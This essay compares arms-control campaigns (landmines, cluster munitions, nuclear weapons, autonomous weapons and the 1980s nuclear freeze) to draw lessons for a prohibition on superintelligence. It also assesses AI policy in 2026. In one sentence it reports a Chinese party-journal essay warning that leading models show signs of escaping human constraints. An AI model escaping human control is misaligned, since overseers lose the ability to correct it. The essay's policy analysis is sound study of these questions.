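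Survivors told diplomats what the mines did. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine in 1982, traveled to conferences in his wheelchair and accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in 1997. Red Cross surgeons supplied figures from their field hospitals. In January 1997, Princess Diana walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of press photographers. But activists also often quoted United Nations estimates of about 110 million mines in the ground, which mine-clearance experts later considered much too high.

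Support from military officers helped campaigners answer military objections to a ban, and let ministers who wanted to sign cite soldiers as well as charities. A 1996 Red Cross study of past wars, written by a retired British brigadier and reviewed by other officers, found that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told Bill Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

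Talks on landmines began in the usual forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which governments restrict particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed to new limits on mines but not to a ban. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa in October. On the last day of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them by asking them to return within 14 months to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

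Austria wrote the first drafts, and Belgium, Norway, South Africa and others hosted or chaired meetings. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute. Opponents could therefore attend as observers but could not stop the treaty.

At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, the right to leave during a war, and a definition that would let it keep the small mines protecting its antitank mines. Campaigners answered with the slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". The conference gave the Americans an extra day to look for a compromise, but they withdrew their proposals, and the other governments adopted the treaty on September 18. In December, 122 governments signed it.

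Refusing the Korean exception kept the strongest military power out of the treaty. But if it had been granted, India, Pakistan and other countries with tense borders could have asked for the same treatment, and it is hard to stigmatize a weapon that the treaty allows wherever a government feels threatened.

### How the mine ban affected outsiders, and why five members left

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. Some governments that never joined also changed their behavior. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, and China stopped exporting them. The political scientist Adam Bower attributes this restraint to the treaty's social pressure on outsiders. That is plausible, but the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years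 before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused all of this restraint. In November 2024, the US government approved sending mines to Ukraine.

Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose again. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties for 2025, or 19 a day, about 84% of them civilians. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

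In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine ban treaty, citing the security situation in their region. All five border Russia or lie close to it, and Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine. The treaty lets a member leave on six months' notice, but not while it is at war. Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty, although ABC News notes that the treaty doesn't allow this. The treaty still binds 162 countries, including new members Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga.

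Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the casualties of 2025 to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals explain little of that year's total, because none took effect before the last days of December. They may do more harm later if other frightened governments copy them, though Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Clearance also continues, with 163 square kilometers cleared in 2025 according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

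Six months' notice would be far too short for a superintelligence treaty, since a departing government would still have its chips.

Campaigners used the same method against cluster munitions as they had against landmines. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs that often fail to explode until someone picks them up. Members of the UN weapons convention failed to agree on a ban in November 2006. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 of them adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

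### The nuclear ban treaty

Doctors in Australia launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007 and copied the landmine campaign. Earlier disarmament talks had mostly concerned deterrence and the balance between arsenals, subjects on which the nuclear powers could claim to know best. ICAN and its allies asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether any hospital system could cope. Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests testified, as landmine survivors had.

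Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on these questions in 2013 and 2014, and 158 governments attended the third. The core states, which included Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to start negotiations. On July 7, 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty that forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it.

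By late 2025, 74 countries had joined the treaty, among them Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and Kazakhstan. No nuclear-armed state or NATO country has joined. In 2016, the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against holding the talks and to stay away if they went ahead. On the day the treaty was adopted, the American, British and French governments said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it".

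Nuclear-armed governments believe that their weapons prevent attacks, and none would give them up without proof that its rivals had done the same. The treaty can't supply that proof because it leaves much of the procedure for verifying disarmament undecided until a nuclear-armed state joins. ICAN's supporters reply that landmines also became shameful before the big powers changed their conduct, and that some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to 600 in 2025. Nuclear-armed states have not shown the restraint that states outside the landmine treaty have shown over mines, probably because an army can replace mines with other weapons fairly easily.

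### Why the campaign against killer robots stalled

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 with experienced staff, Nobel laureates and the support of many AI researchers. Since 2014, governments have been meeting under the UN weapons convention to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer asked in 2020 why a campaign with so many advantages had achieved so little. They compared it with the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, looking at how each described the problem, whom it recruited and where it negotiated. They found that all three recruited similarly, and that the stalled campaign's problems lay mainly in its message and its choice of negotiating forum.

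Unlike mines and lasers, which are objects that each cause a recognizable injury, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Two drones may look identical even if only one chooses its own targets. Campaigners had no photographs of victims, and a wound from an autonomous weapon looks like any other. The phrase "killer robots" got press coverage but made the danger sound like science fiction, which let opponents call the talks premature.

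Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too much on the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, which better software could weaken. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, because it would hold however good the software became. They recommended a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Their criticism was friendly, since Sauer belongs to an academic group that co-founded the campaign and argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that regulating autonomy in weapons is difficult but feasible.

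They advised against leaving the UN convention for another forum. Only 30 of its members then supported a ban, and no government had taken the role that Canada played for landmines. They suggested trying to replace consensus with majority voting, which the convention doesn't rule out. But a government that benefits from consensus has good reason to resist the change.

Superintelligence poses several of the same difficulties. It is a level of ability rather than a kind of object, it has no victims to photograph, and it sounds like science fiction to many people. Arguments based on the failures of present systems will weaken as those systems improve. The argument that companies can't control a system more capable than its makers is stronger, because better performance alone doesn't refute it.

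### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By 2026 many more governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva start negotiations. Counts of support depend on the question asked. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign's figure of 98 states supporting or open to negotiating a binding agreement. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

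The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so the 98 states lost. Under the two-thirds rule used in the landmine talks, they would have had at least 12 more votes than they needed if all of them had voted yes. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the week.

| When | What the draft would have had governments do |
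|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument", possibly not binding, that includes prohibitions |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

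Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text. Governments will then decide whether to make it binding, and any one of them can block that by objecting.

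The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The wording of the decision supports Løvold's gloomy account, though such an account was to be expected in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that Beatrice Fihn founded and that wants a treaty.

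Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's claim that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. That is slightly unfair, because its members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but they have not banned a weapon since they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

The obvious next step for the killer-robots campaign is to leave the convention. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that opponents of landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt. The killer-robots campaign has now been through three review conferences, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. It has the votes to go elsewhere, since a General Assembly resolution on the subject passed by 166 to 3 in December 2024. But leaving would not get it the signatures of the countries that build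 the most advanced weapons. Some of its supporters would accept a treaty without those countries, as the landmine campaigners did.

### Whether states ban only what they do not need

Realists, who explain international politics by power and security, argue that governments give up weapons they have little use for and then describe the decision as humanitarian. On this view, campaigns appear to succeed because they choose weapons that armies could already do without. Countries with safe borders sign, countries with dangerous neighbors don't, and a member leaves if its neighbor becomes dangerous. Realists therefore think the treaty follows the military calculation and adds very little to it.

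One can write the calculation as a rough inequality. A government will give up a weapon if

pG + S > V,

where V is the value of the weapon to that government, G is what it gains if its rivals give theirs up too, p is the chance that they really will, and S is the cost in shame and lost goodwill of keeping it. Campaigners mostly try to raise S, while inspections raise p. Realists hold that S is always small, so a ban needs either a nearly useless weapon or a reliable deal between rivals.

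| Ban | Members | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nearly 190 | All in |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | About 110 | All in |
| Landmines, 1997 | 162 | All out |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 110 | All out |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 74 | All out |

Blinding lasers fit this view well. Roughly thirty militaries had taken an interest in lasers, and the United States at first opposed a ban. The Red Cross held expert meetings on the injuries they would cause, and the American government eventually became a leading supporter. The campaign may have changed minds, but it asked governments to give up very little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or destroy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

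Biological weapons are a harder case. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Yet American trials in the Pacific had suggested that germ weapons could kill over very large areas, and Nixon's advisers worried that poorer countries could use them as a cheap substitute for nuclear bombs. He gave up a weapon that worked because he preferred a world where nobody had it. In the inequality, that preference means a large G.

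A shared interest in a ban was not enough to secure compliance without a way to detect violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992.

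The landmine ban offers evidence both for and against the realist view. The withdrawals of 2025 came largely from Russia's neighbors. But Britain, France and Italy gave up mines that their armies had considered useful a few years earlier, even though no technical change had made them obsolete. Their governments changed position while campaigners were publishing casualty figures and testimony. Shame therefore had some influence where the military stakes were moderate, but it has not visibly moved any government that considered a weapon essential to its survival.

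### A ban without the United States and China

Each country that joins the landmine treaty makes some fields safer, even if its neighbor stays out. But a single country that builds superintelligence could cause a disaster everywhere. If ten countries were able to build it, and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to a ban, the chance that all ten would comply would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The United States and China currently have nearly all the leading developers, so a treaty that 190 other countries signed without them would hardly reduce the danger.

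Smaller countries have one source of leverage over superintelligence that they lacked over landmines. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make machines, chips, memory and materials that AI developers can't easily replace. If they refused to supply anyone training superintelligence, they could slow both big powers. But all four depend on the United States for much of their security, so it is hard to imagine them cutting off American companies against Washington's wishes.

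The alternative is a bargain between the rivals, like the 1963 test ban, in which each side gives something up only because the other does. Such a deal usually contains exceptions that campaigners dislike, and most of its text covers what inspectors may see. It needs few parties at first, and others can join later. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and 191 countries eventually joined it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues follows this pattern by starting with the United States and China.

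| | Treaty of willing states | Bargain between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Landmines, 1997 | Test ban, 1963 |
| Who starts it | Middle powers and campaigners | The states with the weapon |
| Exceptions | As few as possible | Whatever the rivals insist on |
| Main source of compliance | Shame | Fear that the other side will resume |
| Usual failure | The important states stay out | Talks collapse, or one side cheats |

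Whether a bargain is possible depends on what the two governments believe about the technology. Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 100, a catastrophe at −1,000 and a halt by both sides at zero. If the chance of catastrophe is *d*, racing and winning looks better than a joint halt only when

100(1 − d) − 1,000d > 0,

which means that *d* is below about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show what persuasion could achieve. If both governments believe the risk is higher than their own threshold, neither wants to win the race, and the remaining problem is whether each can trust the other to stop. If one of them believes the risk is 1%, it will see a proposed halt as an attempt to take away its lead. Persuading officials of the danger therefore does something that shaming them over landmines did not: it changes V itself.

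American officials have mostly spoken as though the risk were below the threshold. Trump, for example, told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The American position on autonomous weapons in Geneva was consistent with this.

Chinese statements have expressed more concern, but they don't amount to an offer. The news site Ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency promised on November 3 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in a party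 journal can prepare officials for a policy change but can't commit the government to one. China is also behind in the race, so Americans who distrust it can read any Chinese call for a halt as self-interest.

The United States and China have agreed on one relevant limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement shows that the two countries can discuss AI as a shared danger, even though it included no inspections and, as realists would point out, neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

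Middle powers could prepare for a broader agreement by drafting definitions and training inspectors, but they would have to decide when their own treaty takes effect. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries and was in force 15 months after the signing. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, and still isn't in force 30 years later. A superintelligence treaty could combine the two rules, with duties to share information and set up an inspectorate beginning after any 40 ratifications, and limits on training beginning only once the United States and China had joined.

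## How a mass campaign is absorbed: the nuclear freeze

A bargain between the United States and China would take years to negotiate, and Americans would have to keep pressing for it throughout. In the early 1980s, American campaigners called for a similar bargain with the Soviet Union, a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. About seven in ten Americans supported the freeze, and the House of Representatives voted for a version of it, but the two governments never negotiated it. Politicians adopted the campaign's language and won over many of its supporters without meeting its main demand, a process called absorption.

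### From town meetings to Central Park

Peace groups in the late 1970s mostly wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. She turned this idea into a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace groups published in April 1980 (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because their arsenals were roughly equal, neither would fall behind by stopping, and opponents couldn't easily dismiss the proposal as surrender.

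Forsberg planned to win over peace groups, then large national organizations, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. But volunteers in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and 59 of 62 towns voted for it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it won in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. Once in office, Reagan's officials helped the campaign grow by talking openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

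The campaign spread mostly through bodies that already held meetings and votes. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils, 25 national unions and most large religious bodies had also backed it. The Catholic bishops were a partial exception. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, notes that their 1983 letter used the campaign's own words to call for a halt but left out the word "freeze".

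On June 12, 1982, a huge crowd marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. *Calling to Halt* puts it at about 750,000 people, and Wittner at nearly a million. By either count, it was the largest political rally in U.S. history up to that point. That fall, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. About 18 million people voted on it during the year, 60% in favor, according to the Kroc Institute. Polls from 1982 and 1983 found about 72% support. The lower share in the vote suggests that a proposal loses some support when opponents campaign against it, though the states that voted may also have differed from the rest of the country.

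### What the House voted for

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution, well ahead of Forsberg's schedule. Cortright (2024) explains in *Peace Movements and Policy* that the campaign wanted to build more local strength first but couldn't leave politicians to speak for its issue.

Opponents in Congress soon offered their own resolutions, which kept the word "freeze" but put arms reductions first. In August, the House replaced the call for an immediate freeze with a call for one after both countries had sharply reduced their forces to equal levels. Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The substitute passed 204 to 202, so one switched vote would have produced a tie and defeated it.

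The House took up the freeze again in 1983 and debated it for 42 hours (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*). In March, members voted 226 to 195 against exempting Reagan's arms build-up from the freeze (*Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*). But they accepted many other amendments, and the text grew from 16 lines to 152. The House passed the resolution on May 4 by 278 to 149.

The final text, summarized in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, did not bind the president. It called on American negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze, but also to decide "when and how" to achieve one. Until both countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could keep modernizing and deploying its weapons. Even under a freeze, it could replace each old weapon with a new one of the same type. The freeze would also lapse if arms reductions didn't follow within a period that the negotiators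 would choose.

Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told his colleagues that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". Reagan opposed the resolution but called one of its amendments "especially welcome" (Reagan Library, 1983). Even so, Cortright thinks the vote helped the campaign, because news reports gave the impression that the government was adopting the campaign's proposal. That impression could also weaken the campaign, since people who believe the government is acting have less reason to march.

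Twenty days later, the House approved money to develop the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* records 239 votes in favor. Only 157 of the 435 House seats had not voted for the freeze, so the number of members who supported both measures was at least

239 − 157 = 82,

or 29% of those who had voted for the freeze. They could defend themselves by pointing to the resolution, which allowed new weapons until a treaty was in place.

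| Date | Where | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Senate committee | Back Reagan's proposed arms cuts instead of a freeze | Passed |
| August 1982 | House | Put reductions before a freeze | Passed, 204–202 |
| May 4, 1983 | House | Freeze resolution, as amended | Passed, 278–149 |
| May 24, 1983 | House | Money to develop and test the MX | Passed, 239–186 |
| July 1983 | House | Cut $2.6 billion for the first 27 MX missiles | Failed, 207–220 |
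| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58–40 |

The votes on the MX missile show that the movement had some influence. In December 1982, Congress held up money to manufacture the missile. According to Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983), no modern president had lost such a vote on a major weapon before. The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reports that the margin in favor of the missile then narrowed from 53 votes in May to 13 in July, but the majority held. Representative Les AuCoin of Oregon had warned in May that Congress had never permanently canceled a strategic weapon after funding it to that stage. According to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984), the missile was going into production a year later.

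### How the campaign lost force

Many of the arms control experts who endorsed the freeze didn't expect it to happen. The Federation of American Scientists endorsed it in January 1982, then told its members in April that the proposal wasn't very realistic. It hoped the demand would have useful effects anyway. Experts and moderate legislators soon moved to proposals they thought the government might accept. One was the "build-down", under which each country would retire more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed. This would have shrunk the arsenals but left open the production lines that Forsberg wanted to close. Reagan adopted a version of the build-down in October 1983.

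Campaigners also narrowed their own aims, with better results. Lobbyists and local activists eventually got the MX program cut from 200 missiles to 50, which meant 500 new warheads instead of 2,000. Cortright defends this as an achievable goal that trained activists for larger fights. The reduction was real, but a freeze would have prevented all of the new warheads.

The political scientist David Meyer thinks American institutions tend to produce this result. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), he argues that because the Constitution divides power among many offices, challengers can easily get a hearing somewhere but find it very hard to get a decision. Moderate groups become regular participants in hearings and elections (institutionalization), radicals are left out of the discussion (marginalization), and a public argument about whether to build weapons becomes a technical one about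 which to build (depoliticization). He later adds that protest declines when institutions seem able to manage a problem, even if they haven't solved it. If he is right, each concession makes the next protest harder to organize.

Internal disputes also weakened the movement. The sociologist Robert Benford's 1993 article, "Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement", describes how activists in Austin, Texas, argued over what caused the arms race, what to demand and how to present it. Moderates tended to treat the weapons themselves as the problem, whereas radicals blamed militarism or the economic system and thought a freeze would leave the cause untouched. Benford found that such disputes could break up groups and drive members away, but could also help groups divide the work. Such divisions make a movement easier to absorb because officials can split it by satisfying the moderates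 with much less than the radicals want.

In private, White House staff spoke openly of absorbing the movement. Maar found a 1982 memo in which James Cicconi, an assistant to Reagan's chief of staff, argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Another aide advised against mocking people whose beliefs might have moral roots. Reagan began telling audiences that he shared the protesters' fear of nuclear war and differed only about the remedy. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he proposed a new remedy, the missile defense system that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Maar thinks this proposal took away the campaign's momentum. It gave frightened voters a hope that didn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

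The campaign then put much of its effort into the 1984 election. It formed a political committee, Freeze Voter, and thousands of volunteers worked for Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, and for congressional candidates who supported the freeze. Mondale lost 49 states. Reagan won about 59% of the vote, so if 72% of voters favored the freeze, at least

72 + 59 − 100 = 31%

of voters supported both the freeze and the president who refused to negotiate it. That would be more than four in ten of the freeze's supporters. The poll figure comes from 1983 and covers people who didn't vote, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how little a popular demand can cost a politician who rejects it.

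Historians disagree about how much the defeat mattered. In a later book, Maar called the damage to the campaign irreparable. Cortright, who led SANE at the time, replies that SANE and similar groups kept gaining members until about 1986. Both can be right, because the national freeze organization could shrink while its supporters joined other groups. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983, and the campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

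### Whether the campaign won in the end

In December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991, and by 1992 both countries had stopped testing. Wittner concludes that the freeze campaign had achieved its goals. Cortright claims more cautiously that it created a political climate in which Reagan had to negotiate.

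Their best evidence comes from before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In April 1982, a month after the freeze reached Congress, Reagan first declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Reagan said this in private, so he wasn't just trying to calm the public. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election.

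But Reagan didn't move steadily towards moderation. In November 1982 he claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze campaign, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an evil empire. He also had his own reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, writes that Reagan sympathized with the movement's eventual goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Reagan had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the freeze was a national force, although Europe already had large protests. Cortright concedes that the talks remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power.

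The dates help separate the movement's influence from Gorbachev's. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so he can't explain Reagan's earlier change of tone, the first cuts to the MX or the more flexible American negotiating position in late 1983. He could explain the treaties, which all came later. To credit the movement with the treaties as well, historians would need private records showing that Reagan accepted an offer because he feared Congress or the voters, or that Gorbachev used Western protests to overcome his own generals. Wittner quotes Gorbachev as saying that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, but Gorbachev said this to an American newspaper in 1988, when he had good reason to please Western readers.

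Protest and a willing Soviet leader together were evidently not enough to get Reagan to accept an agreement he didn't want. Nuclear testing comes close to an experiment on this point. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, which was part of what the freeze campaign had demanded. Campaigners collected more than a million signatures in three months. A year later, the House voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for all but the smallest American tests. Reagan kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Ten months later, Reagan signed the missile treaty, which closely matched his own proposal of 1981.

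The movement probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate and harder for him to refuse, but it had much less influence over what he signed. In one respect the treaty was better than the freeze, which would have left the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles in place.

### Signs of absorption in 2026

The freeze campaign continued to appear successful even as it was losing. A measure that falls short of a campaign's demand can help achieve it by creating something a halt would need, such as inspectors or a legal power to stop training. But the measure can also take the place of the demand if it mainly persuades people that somebody is handling the problem. The Texas Observer (May 1982) quoted a professor who feared that after a partial victory people would say, "Well, we took care of that."

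| Sign | The freeze | AI policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A milder measure replaces the demand | Reductions first; the build-down | Voluntary access to models before release |
| Opponents help write the rules | Amendments that Reagan welcomed | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Endorsement costs nothing | At least 82 members backed both the freeze and the MX | Company support for "pacing" |
| Votes have no legal force | Referendums; House resolution | Some local votes on data centers |
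| The campaign depends on one party | Mondale in 1984 | Plans for 2028 |
| Staff move into institutions | Washington lobbying; Forsberg advises the government | Safety researchers in government and companies |

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to make testing and approval of AI models compulsory. An executive order the next month called instead for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper the administration accepted testing but not approval.

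In practice, officials have gone further. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as de facto licensing.

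A government that can take a model off the market has one of the powers it would need for a halt, but the framework covers only release, not training or internal use. In early November the administration was also refusing to publish information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what would make officials refuse a release. For now the framework is mostly a substitute for a halt, but it would become a step towards one if Congress made it compulsory, extended it to training and required officials to publish their decisions.

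Anthropic's proposal is similarly mixed. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That would put a power to stop a model into federal law, which is more than the House did for the freeze. But a court would find it very hard to judge such a risk before anyone had been harmed, and the bill would override some state laws that already bind the companies. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. If Congress passed the bill unrevised, campaigners could have fewer enforceable rules than they have now.

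The companies have given up little so far by supporting "pacing" the development of AI. They have paused some training and delayed some releases, which is more than the 82 House members gave up, but they continue to build more capable models. A halt would require the inspection methods requested in the pacing letter. Whether the letter is a step toward a halt or a substitute for one depends on whether governments develop those methods and then use them to stop anything.

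Congress has not yet voted on superintelligence, so House members have not had the chance to weaken a prohibition on the floor. A resolution "expressing concern" would be the easiest measure for a new Democratic majority to pass in 2027, but the freeze suggests that it would change very little. Voters have done better locally. In November, 31 of the 40 results against data centers had legal force, whereas the freeze referendums of 1982 were all advisory. But few of the people who voted against data centers were trying to stop superintelligence.

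Several of the new AI groups have built their plans around the 2028 presidential election, as the freeze campaign did around 1984. This isn't absorption in itself, because an election is the most realistic way to replace a president who opposes a halt, but depending on one party is risky. If only the Democratic nominee supports a prohibition and then loses because of the economy, politicians may conclude that voters rejected the prohibition too. The members of Congress and presidential candidates who contacted Alex Bores about AI this fall were all Democrats, which is a bad sign. The Republicans who want stricter testing could reduce the risk, but most of them have not endorsed a ban.

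It is harder to show that institutions are absorbing the campaign's staff. Safety researchers have moved into government and industry. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name the following year. But Christiano had never led a campaign for a halt, and groups such as PauseAI have few employees to lose. If governments ever agree to a halt, they will also need experts who can inspect AI companies.

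Public support is a poor guide to whether a campaign is being absorbed. Engler and Engler's *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, following the activist Bill Moyer, advises campaigners not to despair when protests fade, as long as a growing share of the public agrees with them. But the freeze had majority support from the first polls and still had it when the Senate set it aside. The conditional prohibition of superintelligence also began with majority support, so its campaigners could lose the same way without any change in the polls.
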